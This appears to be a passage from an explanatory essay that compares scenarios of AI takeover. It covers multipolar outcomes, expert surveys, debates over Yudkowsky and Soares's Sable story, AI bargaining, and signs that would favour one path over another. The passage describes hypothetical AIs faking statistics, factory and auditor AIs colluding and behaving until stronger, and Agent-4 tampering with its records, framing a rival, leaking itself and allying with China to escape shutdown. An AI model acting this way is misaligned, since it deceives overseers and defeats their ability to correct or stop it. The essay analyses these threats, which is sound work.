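| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Slow | Many | Unrelated goals, for which they seek influence | During a war, disaster or cyberattack |
| Soft takeoff with one winner | Slow | One | Varies | When one AI pulls far enough ahead |

Even in a fast takeoff, the economic route can come before the military one if several AIs share power. In the flash economy, a scenario by the researcher Andrew Critch, several AIs become superintelligent within months of each other, so none can simply defeat the rest. They divide up the Earth and each run an industry. The first year is wonderful for people, with free housing and food for much of the world. By the second year everyone depends on the AIs, whose factories are too well defended to attack. People eventually die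 out because industry has used up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

The AIs' goals also affect when the point of no return comes. An AI that must keep crime figures, health statistics and opinion polls all looking good needs great skill before it can ignore people's wishes. One that only wants to produce more has less to fake, so it can do this sooner. Clarke and Martin therefore expect the point of no return to come earlier when the goals are worse. They also expect more small disasters beforehand, because such an AI has less reason to avoid them. Those disasters could warn people, but a patient AI might cause none. If a factory's AI and its auditor's AI both foresee that someone would eventually catch them cheating, both will behave until they are much stronger.

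Specialists had no clear favourite among these stories. Alexis Carlier, Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among possible causes. On average, the researchers gave 16 per cent to a sudden superintelligence, 18 per cent to the first part of *What failure looks like* and 16 per cent to the second. They gave 26 per cent to war and misuse, and the rest to other causes. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

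### Whether detailed stories deserve belief

Each added detail makes a story less likely. If a plot has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole plot has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. Scott Alexander complains in *Book Review* that the Sable story sounds like science fiction and relies too heavily on "parallel scaling", an invented technique that lets one mind think across 200,000 chips. A video for AI in Context retells the story without it. In that version, Sable thinks in words, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself. The technique evidently isn't essential to the story, though the new plot could be just as improbable as the old one.

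Yudkowsky and Soares agree that every detail could be wrong, and they predict only the ending. A person who plays chess against Stockfish can't foresee its moves but can foresee losing. Their reply works if an escaped AI has many separate ways to win. With five schemes that each have a 30 per cent chance, at least one works about 83 per cent of the time. But a failed scheme can get the AI caught and shut down, a risk Stockfish doesn't face. If each attempt also has a 20 per cent chance of ending that way, the AI's overall chance of success falls to about 58 per cent.

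In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, argue that Yudkowsky's theory is impossible to test because it makes predictions about future superintelligence but none about the AI we already have. They point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations it never trained on, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They compare the reply that AI may be hiding its motives to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office of planning to poison the staff.

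Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that one can test a prediction only against a rival prediction. Both sides expect AI to grow more capable and to misbehave now and then until the disaster either happens or doesn't, so optimism about the ending is just as hard to test. This is a fair point, but a theory that could fit any evidence would still be a bad theory. The break-ins of 2026 illustrate the problem, because Yudkowsky's supporters can count them as confirmation even though Barnett and colleagues had already listed AI that cheats to score well among the realistic risks. The order of the routes is easier to test than the ending, because each order implies different events along the way.

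Barnett and colleagues also reject the idea that AI will go straight from harmless to unstoppable. They point out that nobody could easily switch off Microsoft, but Microsoft couldn't easily take over the world either. They expect AI to pass through the same middle ground, where people can notice problems and correct them. This argument is stronger the more gradual the takeoff is. AI might be in the middle ground for only a few days in a takeoff of weeks, but for decades in a drift. Even in a drift, though, an AI that nobody can easily switch off may keep growing.

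### Whether many AIs would check one another

A single winner is more likely in a fast takeoff, as Bostrom argued. This matters because rival AIs might restrain each other, as companies and countries do today. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes three cases: a single dominant AI, which could redistribute everything as it liked; a handful of competing AIs; and almost unlimited numbers of them. Human property and law have some chance of lasting only if there are many AIs that trade peacefully.

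In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that one AI will cross some important threshold first, as a nuclear reaction does when k passes 1, and pull away from rivals that are only slightly worse. They add that it hardly matters to humanity whether one AI or a group carries out the plan.

That depends on whether the group can agree on a plan. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes Yudkowsky's expectation that AIs would bargain, ideally after reading each other's code, so that each got at least as much as it could win by fighting. Suppose two AIs are equally strong and a war between them would destroy 40 per cent of everything. Each can expect 30 per cent from fighting and 50 per cent from an even split, so both prefer the split. People get nothing unless they have something to offer or threaten. But real bargains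 might not be so tidy, the post says, because an AI's values may not fit a formula and the AI may lie about its code. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* similarly objects that a takeover by a huge population of AIs assumes they can coordinate fluidly, which large groups of people with a common interest often can't do.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reworks *AI 2027* with two American rivals only a month behind OpenBrain. Elara-3, a rival's AI, examines OpenBrain's Agent-4 and becomes increasingly confident that it is misaligned. Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human experts can't be certain. The White House orders Agent-4's shutdown anyway. By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has allied itself with China's leading AI. It also leaks itself onto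 the internet and offers help to dozens of governments that fear American domination.

In this story, competition gives people a true warning, but it also gives Agent-4 an ally and somewhere to hide. Because the story is invented, it is no evidence of how often AIs would side with each other against people. It does show that rivalry isn't enough unless at least one AI is trustworthy, people believe it, and governments agree on which AI to shut down.

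### What would favour one order over another

Some observations would make one of these orders more likely:

- A takeoff of weeks, with force first, becomes more likely if AI research keeps speeding up on a fixed stock of chips while the rest of the economy barely changes. An AI that could design a working molecular machine after a handful of experiments would be even stronger evidence. So would a leading company whose lead grew every month.
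- The order in *AI 2027* becomes more likely if AIs train their successors with little human checking and officials ask those same AIs whether the successors are safe. Robot production that doubled every few months with government backing would fit it too.
- A drift becomes more likely if AI spreads through ordinary jobs for years with no burst of research progress. Other signs would be ministries that can't get through a day's outage, and auditors who use the same AI as the companies they audit.
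- All three become less likely if more capable AIs behave better even when they think nobody is watching, if AIs reliably report each other's misconduct, and if institutions regularly practise working without AI.

The evidence from 2026 counts somewhat against a pure drift, because AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic while humanoid robots were still not very useful. It doesn't show which of the faster orders is more likely, because the leading companies were also adding chips quickly and nobody had seen how fast research would go without the added chips. Evidence for a takeoff of weeks would also arrive last, perhaps only days before it was too late to use, so not having seen it yet is little reason to rule out such a takeoff.
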